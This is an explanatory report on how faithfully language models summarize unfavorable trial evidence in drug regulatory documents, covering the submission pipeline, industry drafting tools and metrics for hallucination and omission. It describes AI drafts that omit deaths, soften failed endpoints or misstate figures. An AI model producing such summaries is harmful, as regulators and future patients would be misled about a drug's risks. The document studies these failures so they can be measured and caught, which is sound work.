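# Can Language Models Faithfully Summarize Adverse Evidence in Drug Regulatory Submissions?

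## How trial results become a regulatory submission

Before a company can sell a new medicine, a regulator has to judge whether its benefits outweigh its harms. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in the European Union it is mainly the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The company responsible for the trials, called the sponsor, submits the results in an application that can run to many thousands of pages. Regulators can check the data on individual patients, but they navigate the application by reading text that the sponsor wrote: a report on each trial, short accounts of patients who came to harm, and summaries that combine results across trials. Drug companies now use large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text, to write first drafts of these documents.

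The interests of sponsor and regulator diverge most over adverse evidence, meaning findings that count against the drug. Adverse evidence about efficacy includes a trial that misses its primary endpoint (the main outcome, prespecified in the protocol), a benefit that appears in one trial but not in a second of the same design, and an effect that wears off with long use. Adverse evidence about safety includes deaths, serious adverse events, abnormal laboratory results and withdrawals from treatment.

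An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence in a trial participant, whether or not the drug caused it. *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1995), usually known as E3, defines an event as serious if it kills the patient, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. E3 comes from ICH, the international body through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical requirements. "Severe" describes how intense an event is, so a severe headache that passes at home is not serious, but a mild heart attack that leads to a night in hospital is.

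### From the trial site to the tables

In a hypothetical trial, 400 patients receive a new arthritis drug and 400 receive placebo. On day 43, a 61-year-old woman on the drug goes to hospital with jaundice, and blood tests show liver injury. The investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial at that site, describes the event on an electronic form as "jaundice, liver enzymes very high". The investigator also records its dates, severity and outcome, what happened to the study treatment, and an opinion on whether the drug was the cause. The form reduces a hospital file of perhaps fifty pages to a line of text and some coded fields.

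Because the case is serious, the site also alerts the sponsor's safety department, which opens its own, fuller record. Under the European Commission's guidance on collecting, verifying and presenting adverse events, the sponsor is responsible for recording adverse events and for reporting to national authorities any suspected reactions that are both serious and unexpected. A regulator may therefore learn of the woman's illness long before any application arrives.

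Investigators describe the same illness in different words, so medical coders match each description to a term in a standard dictionary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). FDA's *M4E(R2): The CTD — Efficacy* (2017) explains that the aim is to collect synonyms under a single "preferred term". Suppose two more patients on the drug develop liver injury, and their investigators write "hepatitis" and "raised liver enzymes". A coder who stays close to the wording could record the three cases under three preferred terms, each with one patient in 400, or 0.25%. Grouped together, the cases make three in 400, or 0.75%, against none on placebo. Safety reviewers look for this sort of pattern, although it does not prove harm. ICH wants sponsors to show the investigator's original term and also to group related events, so that the true rate "is not obscured".

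Statisticians then turn the database into tables, listings and figures (TLFs). A listing has one row for each event in each patient. A table counts patients, so it includes the woman in a total but omits the timing of her case (day 43) and her laboratory values. ICH calls for complete tables of all adverse events, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused them, with patient identification numbers so that a reviewer can trace each case. It also calls for a shorter table of relatively common events in the body of the report, and gives 1% of the treated group as an example of a cutoff. Three liver cases in 400 patients fall below that cutoff even after grouping, so the table that most readers see first omits them and the text has to report them.

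### The clinical study report

The clinical study report (CSR) is the full account of one trial. The ICH E3 guideline divides it into 16 sections, and EMA still lists the 1995 text as the current version on its page *ICH E3 Structure and content of clinical study reports*. The first eight sections contain the title page, synopsis, table of contents, abbreviations, ethics, investigators, introduction and objectives. Section 9 describes the trial plan, and section 10 describes the patients, including those who left early. Section 11 reports efficacy, section 12 reports safety, and section 13 discusses both. Section 14 contains tables and figures that are too bulky for the main text. Section 15 lists the references, and section 16 contains the appendices, which include the protocol and individual patient listings.

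Some findings belong in both section 11 and section 12. If a patient stops treatment because of nausea, that is a safety finding, and it also leaves the patient without a final efficacy result. ICH warns that conclusions based only on patients who completed a trial can mislead, and asks for an analysis of all randomized patients, or at least of everyone with any measurements during the study. It also says subgroup analyses are not meant to "salvage" a trial that does not otherwise support the drug. Sponsors may sometimes submit an abbreviated report on a seriously flawed or aborted study, but it must still describe safety in full.

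The woman with jaundice appears in the CSR several times, at different levels of detail. She has a row in the appendix and another in the section 14 listing of serious events, and she is included in the counts. Section 12 should cover what the serious events mean, in particular whether any of them points to an important, previously unsuspected adverse effect. The synopsis has little room for detail because it usually covers the entire trial in no more than three pages. A typical sentence there might read, "Serious adverse events occurred in 14 patients (3.5%) on the drug and 12 (3.0%) on placebo." A reader would learn nothing about the liver from that sentence, even if every number in it were right.

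She also gets a safety narrative, a short account of what happened to her. ICH asks for the nature and intensity of the event, the clinical course leading up to it, its timing relative to the drug, relevant laboratory results, whether and when the patient stopped the drug, countermeasures, post-mortem findings, and the investigator's opinion on the cause, with the sponsor's opinion where appropriate. It also asks for the patient's age, sex, other illnesses, other medicines, dose and length of treatment. The narrative is the only part of the CSR that presents the events in sequence. Suppose she had started an antibiotic a week before the jaundice, and her enzymes fell after she stopped the study drug while she was still taking the antibiotic. A narrative that mentioned the antibiotic but not the recovery would steer the reader toward the wrong cause. ICH also allows sponsors to omit, or describe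 very briefly, events that were clearly unrelated to the drug, so an early judgment about causation can determine whether a narrative is written.

### Summaries across studies, the overview and the label

The CSRs go into a larger package, the Common Technical Document (CTD), a shared format that lets a company file broadly the same application with regulators in different regions. FDA describes five modules:

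- Module 1 holds regional paperwork, including the proposed label.
- Module 2 holds the summaries.
- Module 3 covers the drug's quality.
- Module 4 holds the nonclinical study reports, such as animal toxicology.
- Module 5 holds the CSRs and any formal analyses that combine several studies.

A reviewer who starts with Module 2 therefore meets the woman's case, if at all, at several removes from her hospital file.

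An integrated summary brings together the safety or efficacy results from all studies of a drug. Suppose three of the 400 patients who took a drug in one trial had liver injury, and none of the 1,600 who took it in four other trials did. Pooling the trials lowers the rate from 0.75% to 0.15%. But if the injury takes about six weeks to appear and the other trials lasted only four, the pooled rate is a poor guide to the risk of longer treatment. In its guidance, FDA warns that pooling can hide real differences and advises sponsors to present separately any study with an unusual pattern of adverse events. It also advises them to report total events regardless of presumed cause, because judgments of causation are subjective and may exclude unexpected harms that the drug caused. For efficacy, the summary should compare all studies designed to test whether the drug works, including those with negative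 or inconclusive results.

Module 2 contains two clinical documents, the Clinical Summary and the Clinical Overview. The Clinical Summary is a detailed factual account. In its answers to applicants' questions, FDA estimated that it would run to 50 pages or more. The Clinical Overview is an interpretation of about 30 pages, in which the sponsor weighs benefits against risks and discusses the strengths and limits of the evidence. It is partly an argument for approval. Under FDA's guidance, the sponsor should explore unresolved issues and explain why they should not prevent approval. The benefit-risk section concentrates on "key" risks, which the sponsor selects for their frequency, severity or importance to public health. Three liver injuries might get a paragraph here, or half a sentence. It is harder to tell fair argument from softening in this document than anywhere else in the application.

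The last document in the chain is the label, the prescribing information for doctors. The sponsor proposes the text and negotiates the final wording with the regulator. The three cases may lead to an instruction to monitor liver function or an entry in the list of uncommon reactions, or they may not be reflected in the label at all.

The division of labor varies between companies, but it usually looks something like this:

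| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial-site record | Investigator and site staff | Sponsor's monitors, against hospital notes; data managers |
| Coded terms | Medical coders | A sponsor physician |
| TLFs | Statisticians and programmers | A second programmer, who reproduces the important outputs |
| Safety narrative | Medical writers or safety staff | Safety physicians |
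| CSR | Medical writers, with the trial's physician and statistician | The study team; quality-control staff, against the TLFs |
| Integrated summary | Statisticians and medical writers | Clinical, safety and regulatory staff |
| Clinical Overview | A senior physician with a medical writer | Senior clinical and regulatory staff |
| Label | Regulatory, clinical and safety staff | The regulator |

ICH also asks the investigator, or the sponsor's responsible medical officer if the regulator accepts that, to sign the CSR. The signer confirms that they have read the report and that, to the best of their knowledge, it "accurately describes the conduct and results of the study". Drug law and newer guidance on AI place further duties on the sponsor.

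Most of these checks compare a document with the one it is directly based on. A quality-control reader with the tables open will notice a 3 miscopied as an 8, but can easily miss a finding missing from the text because there is no sentence to check.

### How a language model writes a draft

A language model generates text a small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. A drafting tool combines the model with ordinary software. The user selects the source documents, typically the protocol and the TLFs, and the software converts the tables into a form the model can process. A template supplies the headings and any standard wording. For each heading, the software retrieves the passages and tables that seem relevant and combines them with a prompt, a written instruction such as "summarize the serious adverse events in each treatment group". The model generates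 a paragraph from this material, the software places it in the template, and a medical writer edits the result. Engineers call this approach retrieval-augmented generation. AI Verify Foundation's *Clinical Study Report Authoring*, a case study of a tool at the drug company Merck, describes much the same arrangement, in which fixed rules extract the relevant trial information, a library of prompts governs the generated text, and the output is a 14-section draft that authors can revise.

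An unfavorable finding can be lost before the model generates any text. In 2023, Pfizer asked six outside companies to generate safety text from tables. *Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports* (Landman, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes how the companies prepared their input. Some used filters or strict inclusion and exclusion rules. Some let a person correct the extracted tables before generation, which made the extraction much more accurate. A filter with a 1% cutoff would remove all three liver cases from the prompt, and even a model that summarized the remaining data faithfully could not report them. If the cases do reach the prompt, the model still has to select them from hundreds of other rows.

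### Which companies use these tools, and what they claim

Landman and colleagues wrote that, at the time of Pfizer's challenge, no software for producing CSRs used a language model as its main engine. They forecast time savings of 20% in the near term and up to 50% after further development. They made these forecasts after an experiment in which the most capable model available to the teams was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old.

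Merck went from development to real submissions within about two years. Merck (2025) announced in June that earlier in the year it had submitted its first live CSRs from a new in-house platform. It said the time to produce a first draft, including full human review, had fallen from an average of 180 hours to 80, and from two or three weeks to three or four days. The software itself takes as little as five minutes. The consultancy McKinsey, which helped build the platform, gives the same figures and adds that the platform covers 14 required CSR sections in Merck's highest-volume therapeutic areas. Merck planned to extend it across its late-stage pipeline by the end of 2025.

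Novo Nordisk's reported time savings are larger but harder to interpret. They come from *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, an undated customer story by Anthropic, which supplies the company's model. The headline figure is a drop from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Further down, a Novo Nordisk director says CSR writing time fell by 90%, which would reduce ten weeks to one. Presumably ten minutes is how long the software runs, and one week is closer to the time a writer spends. The company's writers had averaged 2.3 CSRs a year. Its stated goal is to automate the production of whole CTDs.

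In January 2026 the Danish company Genmab said it intended to use Anthropic's Claude to automate work after a trial ends, including the analysis, tables, figures and CSRs, according to Aaj TV's *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions*. If one system produces both the tables and the text, comparing them is no longer an independent check. In 2025 a vice president at the software vendor Yseop told Drug Discovery and Development that the time spent on CSRs, clinical summaries and overviews could be cut by 50% to 70%.

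Regulatory departments have become more cautious about AI's benefits. *Regulatory's AI Payoff Is Showing Up In The Least Glamorous Places* (Schell, December 2026) reports on surveys by the consultancy Gens & Associates. In January 2025, 22% of regulatory respondents thought near-term expectations of AI's business benefits were too high. By autumn 2026, the figure was 85% in a survey of 48 companies. The question covered all uses of AI in regulatory work, not only drafting CSRs.

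Nearly all of these figures measure speed. The main exception is Merck's statement that errors in CSR drafts fell by 50%, in categories "such as data, messaging, citations, terminology and typography". Merck did not publish error counts or describe how it found the errors. Because the total combines typing mistakes with wrong data, it could halve without any drop in serious errors. The categories also don't include omissions, unless Merck counts them under "messaging".

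The testing company Resaro also ran an external test of Merck's tool, looking for unsupported, contradictory and missing content. AI Verify Foundation reports that the test covered one CSR from one publicly available trial. Resaro could not get direct access to the original protocol and TLFs, so it reconstructed the source material from the generated CSR itself. Any adverse finding omitted entirely from the CSR would therefore also have been missing from the reconstructed source.

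## What makes a summary faithful and how faithfulness is scored

A faithful summary contains only claims that its source supports, and it keeps what matters in the source. A summary can meet one condition and fail the other. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, point out that researchers have mostly looked for unsupported claims (hallucinations), although clinicians reviewing AI summaries of medical records more often find missing information. They cite a review of 147 such summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

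### Three kinds of error in an invented trial

The trial in this example is invented, and its drug is not the arthritis drug described earlier. It has 400 patients on the drug and 400 on placebo. Patients on the drug did slightly better on the primary endpoint, but with p = 0.11. That means a difference at least this large would turn up about 11 times in 100 even if the drug did nothing. The usual limit is 5 in 100, so the trial missed its endpoint. Four safety results also count against the drug:

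| Patients with at least one | Drug (400) | Placebo (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse event | 48 (12.0%) | 28 (7.0%) |
| Death | 6 (1.5%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Raised liver enzymes | 20 (5.0%) | 4 (1.0%) |
| Withdrawal because of an adverse event | 36 (9.0%) | 16 (4.0%) |

A faithful summary can report all five unfavorable findings in one sentence: "The trial did not meet its primary endpoint (p = 0.11), and more patients on the drug than on placebo had serious adverse events (48 versus 28), died (6 versus 2), had raised liver enzymes (20 versus 4) or withdrew because of adverse events (36 versus 16)."

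An omission is a finding that the summary should report but does not. For example, a summary might say, "The trial did not meet its primary endpoint (p = 0.11), and serious adverse events occurred in 48 patients on the drug and 28 on placebo." This omits the deaths, the liver results and the withdrawals. Fatal events are serious by definition, so the counts include them, but a reader can't tell from the counts whether anyone died.

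Softening makes a finding seem smaller, less certain or less important than the source shows. A softened summary might read, "The drug showed a numerical trend toward benefit and was generally well tolerated, with a small number of deaths in both groups." A reader would not learn from this that the trial had failed or that three times as many patients died on the drug as in the other group, though it is hard to call any part of it false. Eight deaths among 800 patients is a small number, and both groups had deaths. Placement can also soften a finding, for instance if the deaths appear only in a footnote.

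A misstatement contradicts the source. An example is "Serious adverse events occurred in 28 patients on the drug and 48 on placebo," where both numbers are in the table but are assigned to the wrong groups.

A summary is also unfaithful if it exaggerates a harm. "The drug tripled the risk of death" would be an exaggeration here, because a split of 6 deaths to 2 could easily arise by chance in a trial of this size.

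A draft may also contain a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as "Liver enzymes returned to normal after patients stopped treatment" when the tables do not show what happened to those patients. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) separate accuracy from consistency in *SummaC* because a true statement that is not in the source document still makes the summary inconsistent with it. In a submission, an unsupported reassurance is a problem even if it is true, because the regulator cannot trace it to any data.

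Real errors often fall into more than one category. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a summary that included the sentence "Blood pressure remained within normal limits" for a day when the patient's systolic pressure was abnormally high. The summary both omitted the abnormal reading and misstated it. Other errors change only how certain a statement is. In summaries of mental health records, *CliniCIRCA* (2026) attributes roughly half of the errors of meaning to stating uncertain information as fact and adding unsupported detail about medicines, such as "twice a day" when the note gave no schedule for the drug. In a safety narrative, stating uncertain information as fact could turn "possibly unrelated to treatment" into "unrelated to treatment".

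### Precision and recall

Two ratios correspond to the two conditions for faithfulness:

Precision = claims in the draft that the source supports ÷ all claims in the draft

Recall = required findings that the draft reports ÷ all required findings

Omitting a finding, however serious, can't lower a summary's precision if every remaining statement is true. The example of omission above makes two claims, one about the endpoint and one about serious adverse events. Both are true, so its precision is 2/2, or 100%. It reports two of the five unfavorable findings, so its recall is 2/5, or 40%. If the model adds ten accurate statements about dosing and study sites, precision is 12/12, still 100%, and recall is still 40%. If it then deletes the statement about serious adverse events, precision stays at 100% and recall falls to 20%.

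A recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the scorer counts as reporting a finding. The softened sentence mentions deaths, so a lenient scorer would give it credit for them. A stricter rule could require the number of patients in each group, or at least a clear statement of which group did worse. Under that rule, the softened sentence reports none of the five findings.

### Word overlap

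The oldest of the common automatic scores compares a draft with a reference summary that a person has written. Lin, in *ROUGE*, a paper from 2004, introduced a family of such measures. The basic one counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words:

ROUGE-N = n-grams in the reference that also appear in the draft ÷ all n-grams in the reference

Suppose the reference is "Serious adverse events occurred in 48 patients on the drug and 28 on placebo", and the draft is the same sentence with the two numbers swapped. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, is 14/14 (100%) because all 14 words of the reference appear in the draft. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, is 9/13 (69%) because the swap breaks 4 of the 13 pairs. A harmless rewording could easily score lower. Lin's own example shows the same weakness. The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get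 the same ROUGE-2 score against the reference "police killed the gunman". Lin also proposed variants that take more account of word order.

ROUGE is a form of recall, so omissions lower the score, but it gives every n-gram the same weight. With a 500-word reference, omitting the four-word phrase "deaths (6 against 2)" lowers ROUGE-1 by less than one percentage point. Omitting a sentence about study sites would lower it more. ROUGE also needs a human summary of the same trial, which a company drafting a new report does not have.

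*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared several automatic scores with human judgments of faithfulness in news summaries. The correlation was 0.32 for ROUGE-1 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. It was between 0.83 and 0.84 for two methods that used GPT-4 as a judge. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, warns that ROUGE may be insufficient in medicine because it measures surface similarity and not whether the summary preserves the clinical meaning.

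### Atomic facts

Sentences are awkward units to grade, because one sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. Their method splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against a chosen source:

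FActScore = atomic facts that the source supports ÷ all atomic facts in the text

The sentence "Serious adverse events occurred in 48 patients on the drug and 28 on placebo, and none of them was fatal" contains three atomic facts: the count on the drug, the count on placebo, and the absence of deaths. The counts are right, but there were eight deaths, so the score is 2/3, or 67%. This is more informative than marking the whole sentence wrong, but denying the deaths lowers the score no more than a wrong count would.

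Min and colleagues note that FActScore measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less. In their test, ChatGPT declined 14% of requests for a biography. FActScore excludes those cases, which they think probably raised ChatGPT's score.

The method also rests on three assumptions that suit biographies better than drug trials. The first is that whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate. Support for a claim like "generally well tolerated" is debatable, so the method has no good way to score softening. The second is that every fact matters equally, but deaths and liver enzymes matter more than the number of study sites. The third is that pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. They do conflict whenever an investigator blames the drug for an event and the sponsor does not, since both opinions belong in the CSR.

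### Entailment scores

One text entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. A model trained for natural language inference takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To score a summary, researchers use the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.

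Laban and colleagues found that comparing two whole texts at once works badly. In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed its summary, although one of the three summary sentences had no support. Their remedy is to compare the texts sentence by sentence:

1. Split the source into M sentences and the summary into N sentences.
2. For every pair, have the model estimate the probability E(i, j) that source sentence i entails summary sentence j.
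3. For each summary sentence, keep only the highest of these values, which represents its best support anywhere in the source.
4. Average the N values that remain.

The score is (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j). In the same example, the highest values for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The low value shows which sentence is unsupported, and deleting that sentence raises the score to 0.985.

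That deletion improves the summary, but deleting any low-scoring sentence raises the average, even when the sentence is true. "Five times as many patients on the drug had raised liver enzymes" is true of the invented trial, but to recognize this, the model has to find the right row of a table and divide 20 by 4. A model trained on ordinary prose may well give the sentence a low score, and a company that selected drafts by their average entailment score would then favor drafts without it. Even on the news summaries for which Laban and colleagues designed the method, their better version judged consistency correctly only 74.4% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

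Entailment can also run in the other direction, with the summary as the premise and a required finding as the hypothesis. If the summary does not entail "six patients on the drug died", it has probably left that finding out. Used this way, entailment measures recall, though not yet well, and only for findings that somebody has supplied. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested how well such a check separated meeting summaries that contained a given fact from those that lacked it. The check scored 0.640, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

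A July 2026 benchmark evaluated summaries of 200 clinical trials in cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes. The trials came from a database built on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized every trial for three audiences (healthcare providers, patients and payers), which made 1,800 summaries. An entailment model scored all of them. A human annotator scored 51 on six dimensions of faithfulness, including unsupported claims, safety representation and selective reporting, using a scale from 1 to 3 on which higher was better.

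Unsupported claims were the most common failing in all three models, with a mean score of 1.55. Safety representation and selective reporting had better mean scores, though the models differed more on selective reporting than on most dimensions. The entailment score correlated modestly with the annotator's overall scores (0.304, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53). Its correlation with the scores for unsupported claims was effectively zero (−0.058), so it gave no useful information about the failing the annotator found most often.

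The benchmark's author suggests that a plausible invented claim can get a high entailment score because nothing in the trial record contradicts it. That would be an error by the entailment model, since a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts is neutral by definition and should score low. The mean scores were low for every summarizing model, between 0.16 and 0.25. We can't tell from the scores alone whether most of the sentences lacked support or the entailment model often failed to recognize support in the clipped language of a registry entry.

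The sample is also too small to settle the question. With 51 summaries, a correlation of −0.058 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.22. Only one annotator scored the summaries, so nobody knows whether another would have given similar scores. Khoruzhaya and colleagues required at least two independent experts for each review. The source for each trial was a record of only seven fields, which can describe a trial's design and main outcome without including its adverse event tables. If those tables are missing, a test could catch invented safety claims but not omitted harms. None of the three models tested is among the strongest now available.

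The benchmark also added relevant research abstracts to the prompt to see if this improved faithfulness. Across 1,800 comparisons, mean entailment rose by 0.0125. With so many comparisons, this is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but the gain is tiny against an average of about 0.19, and there is no sign that it means fewer unsupported claims. The abstracts might even lead to more of them, by giving the model true statements that are not in the trial record.

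### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. The evaluator gives it the source, the draft and written instructions, and it returns a score or a list of errors. Judges can handle paraphrase and simple arithmetic better than the earlier methods, and can include reasons with their results. Resaro used a model judge in its test of Merck's drafting tool.

The method of Song and colleagues shows how a judge can measure both sides of faithfulness. In one prompt, the judge labels each sentence of the summary as correct or as containing a particular type of error. In another, it goes through a list of key facts and decides whether the summary contains each one. Three scores follow:

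- Faithfulness = sentences without an error ÷ all sentences in the summary
- Completeness = key facts found in the summary ÷ all key facts on the list
- Conciseness = sentences that match a key fact ÷ all sentences in the summary

Here "faithfulness" means the share of a summary's sentences that are correct, which is narrower than the definition at the start of this section. In the researchers' example, a three-sentence summary scores 33% for faithfulness because one sentence is correct, 75% for completeness because it covers three of four key facts, and 66% for conciseness because two sentences relate to a key fact. On news summaries, GPT-4 classified sentences as correct or incorrect with 86.4% accuracy, averaged over the two classes.

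A judge told only to check whether the draft is accurate measures precision, so it should pass the draft that reports two findings of five. Adding "and is anything important missing?" does not reliably fix this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found judges close to guessing on omissions in medical notes. A judge's overall verdict can also contradict its own detailed grading. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of medical advice from chatbots, had an evaluation prompt with a tag for answers that addressed every critical action. The judge gave this tag to 329 answers, but in the same evaluation it graded 98 of them as missing at least one critical action.

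Judges also raise false alarms. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) compared a judge with clinicians on notes of medical consultations. Only 52% of the hallucinations the judge reported were real, or 57% counting real errors that it had put in the wrong category. Most of the rest were legitimate summarizing, such as changing a plural to "bilateral". A judge this strict might flag a CSR draft for reporting 20 patients in 400 as 5%.

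Precision and recall apply to the judge as well as to the draft. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) used a judge to look for errors in models' reasoning about clinical notes, and a clinical expert then checked a sample of 200. When the judge reported an omission, it was right 97.83% of the time. That figure is the judge's precision, and it doesn't measure how many omissions the judge missed. In the invented trial, a judge that flagged the missing deaths but not the missing liver results and withdrawals would still have 100% precision.

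### Why recall needs a list

Because an omission leaves no text to check, an evaluator has to know what should have been there, and that requires a decision about importance. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, express this in a definition. They give each sentence in the source two labels, one for whether it is important enough to belong in the summary and one for whether the summary covers it. The true omissions are the sentences that are important and not covered:

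True omissions = {source sentences with importance = 1 and coverage = 0}

Without the importance label, every unused line of a 300-page set of tables would count as an omission. The table below applies this to the methods described so far.

| Method | What it checks | Does it detect an omission? |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Words of a reference summary against the draft | Weakly, and only if the reference contains the finding |
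| Atomic facts | Each fact in the draft against the source | No |
| Entailment, source to draft | Each sentence in the draft against the source | No |
| Entailment, draft to listed finding | Each required finding against the draft | Sometimes, for findings on the list |
| Model judge without a list | The whole draft against the source | Unreliably |
| Model judge with a list | Each required finding against the draft | Often, for findings on the list |

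Measuring a summary's recall requires knowing which facts it should contain, not just how many. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) criticizes earlier measures that divided the number of supported facts in a text by a preset number of expected facts. If the preset number were five, a summary with five supported facts about trial design would get full marks for recall even if it mentioned no harms.

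The source of the list matters just as much, because evaluators often take a human summary as the standard, and human summaries have gaps too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. An evaluator who took these notes as the standard would mark a model down for correctly including facts the clinician left out.

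Lin and colleagues took a cheaper approach, training a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's notes a clinician would include in the hospital summary. The model ranks the sentences of a new record, and a judge checks whether an AI-written summary covers the top 100. In a blinded review of 25 admissions, this system found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed, against 3.3 for a system in which a language model judged importance. The approach would carry a particular risk for drug submissions. If sponsors' past reports tended to leave out a certain kind of harm, a model trained on those reports would learn to rank that harm low, and the judge would not check whether new summaries included it.

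Song and colleagues prefer lists written by people, who understand what matters in their field. For a CSR, much of the list exists before anyone drafts the text. The protocol names the primary endpoint, and ICH E3 calls for deaths, other serious events and withdrawals. Four of the five findings in the invented trial would be on any list based on these two documents. The liver results need more judgment, because someone has to decide whether 20 cases against 4 is a signal. Whoever writes the list should work from the protocol and the tables, preferably before seeing the draft. If the list is taken from the draft, recall is 100% regardless of what is missing. The reconstructed source that Resaro had to use has this flaw.

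Published error rates are also hard to compare because they use different denominators. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences in a study of AI-generated clinical notes, and reported a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence and an omission rate of 3.45%. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, counted whole summaries instead, and found that 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained a hallucination and 47% an omission. At 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination, if errors fell independently. Error rates also depend on length. Bedi and colleagues used one model on five kinds of document and found omission rates per sentence from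 9.3% for short radiology reports to 61.0% for long hospital records that the model had to cut to a tenth of their length. Summaries across many trials involve even heavier cutting.

### Weighting errors by severity

Plain recall treats the loss of the deaths and the loss of the withdrawals as equal. An evaluator can give each finding a weight instead:

Weighted recall = total weight of the findings reported ÷ total weight of all required findings

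Suppose deaths and the primary endpoint each get a weight of 4, serious adverse events and liver enzymes 3 each, and withdrawals 2, for a total of 16. The draft that reports only the endpoint and the serious adverse events then scores 7/16, or 44%, compared with 40% when all five findings count equally. A draft that omits only the deaths scores 12/16, or 75%, compared with 80%. The weights change the scores little, and 75% could still pass as a decent score for a document that omits six deaths on the drug. It makes more sense to fail any draft that omits a finding this important, whatever its average score.

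Researchers have tried several severity scales on medical text. *IatroBench* scores the harm from missing information on a scale of 0 to 4 and multiplies the score by an urgency weight, which is 4.0 for emergencies in which minutes count and 1.0 for control cases in which caution is the right answer. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) uses the World Health Organization's categories, which run from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. A clinician classified each of 178 failures by the likely result of following the system's advice without further review.

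Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted a method that engineers use to anticipate equipment failures. Reviewers rate each type of error on three five-point scales: how often it occurs, how severe it is, and how hard it is to detect. In the traditional version of the method, engineers multiply the three ratings. Suppose a swapped number and a missing liver finding both rate 2 for occurrence and 4 for severity. If quality control would almost certainly catch the swapped number, it gets a 1 for detectability and the product is 8. If nobody is likely to notice the missing finding, it gets a 5 and the product is 40. Rating detectability suits regulatory documents because quality control tends to miss omissions. The framework has been tested only on 36 discharge summaries from four patients, where reviewers reached good agreement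 on severity and detectability.

Graders do not readily agree on severity. Fox and colleagues had two advanced models grade how much clinical details mattered, and the models agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric that defined critical, supporting and peripheral facts, agreement between two graders rose to 0.66. The rubric may not explain the whole increase, because the pair of models and some of the items also changed. An independent clinician later applied the rubric to 12 findings and gave the same grade in 9 cases and was one grade away in the other 3.

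None of these scales fits a drug submission exactly, because they all measure harm to the patient the text describes. In the emergency department study, individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, and a doctor who had met the patient could often correct them. Readers of a CSR, however, decide whether thousands of other people should take the drug. If the text omits the 20 cases of raised liver enzymes, the patients in the trial are no worse off, but future patients' doctors may get a label with no instruction to test the liver.

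## How human writers report unfavorable results

A company that adopts a drafting model will compare it with the people who would otherwise write the document. Those people also omit and soften unfavorable results. Researchers have measured how often they do this, but nearly always in journal articles, which anyone can read. There is much less evidence on clinical study reports (CSRs) and safety narratives.

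### Spin in journal articles

Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than its results justify. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues (2010) classified a reporting strategy as spin if it highlighted a benefit when the primary outcome was not statistically significant, or distracted readers from that outcome. They included these strategies "whatever their motive", so the definition applies equally well to a language model, which may have no motive.

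One study examined 616 reports of randomized trials published in December 2006 and kept the 72 that had a clearly identified primary outcome with a p-value of 0.05 or above. Two readers then appraised each article using a standard form.

| Part of the article | Articles with spin (out of 72) |
|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18.0%) |
| Abstract, results | 27 (37.5%) |
| Abstract, conclusions | 42 (58.3%) |
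| Main text, results | 21 (29.2%) |
| Main text, discussion | 31 (43.1%) |
| Main text, conclusions | 36 (50.0%) |

Spin was most common where writers interpret results and least common in titles and in the results section of the main text. In 17 of the abstracts, the conclusions addressed only how well the treatment worked. The rates are imprecise because they come from only 72 articles (the 95% confidence interval for abstract conclusions runs from 46% to 70%). In a CSR, the synopsis corresponds to the abstract and section 13 to the discussion. The rates may differ in CSRs, but the synopsis and section 13 are good places for a checker to start.

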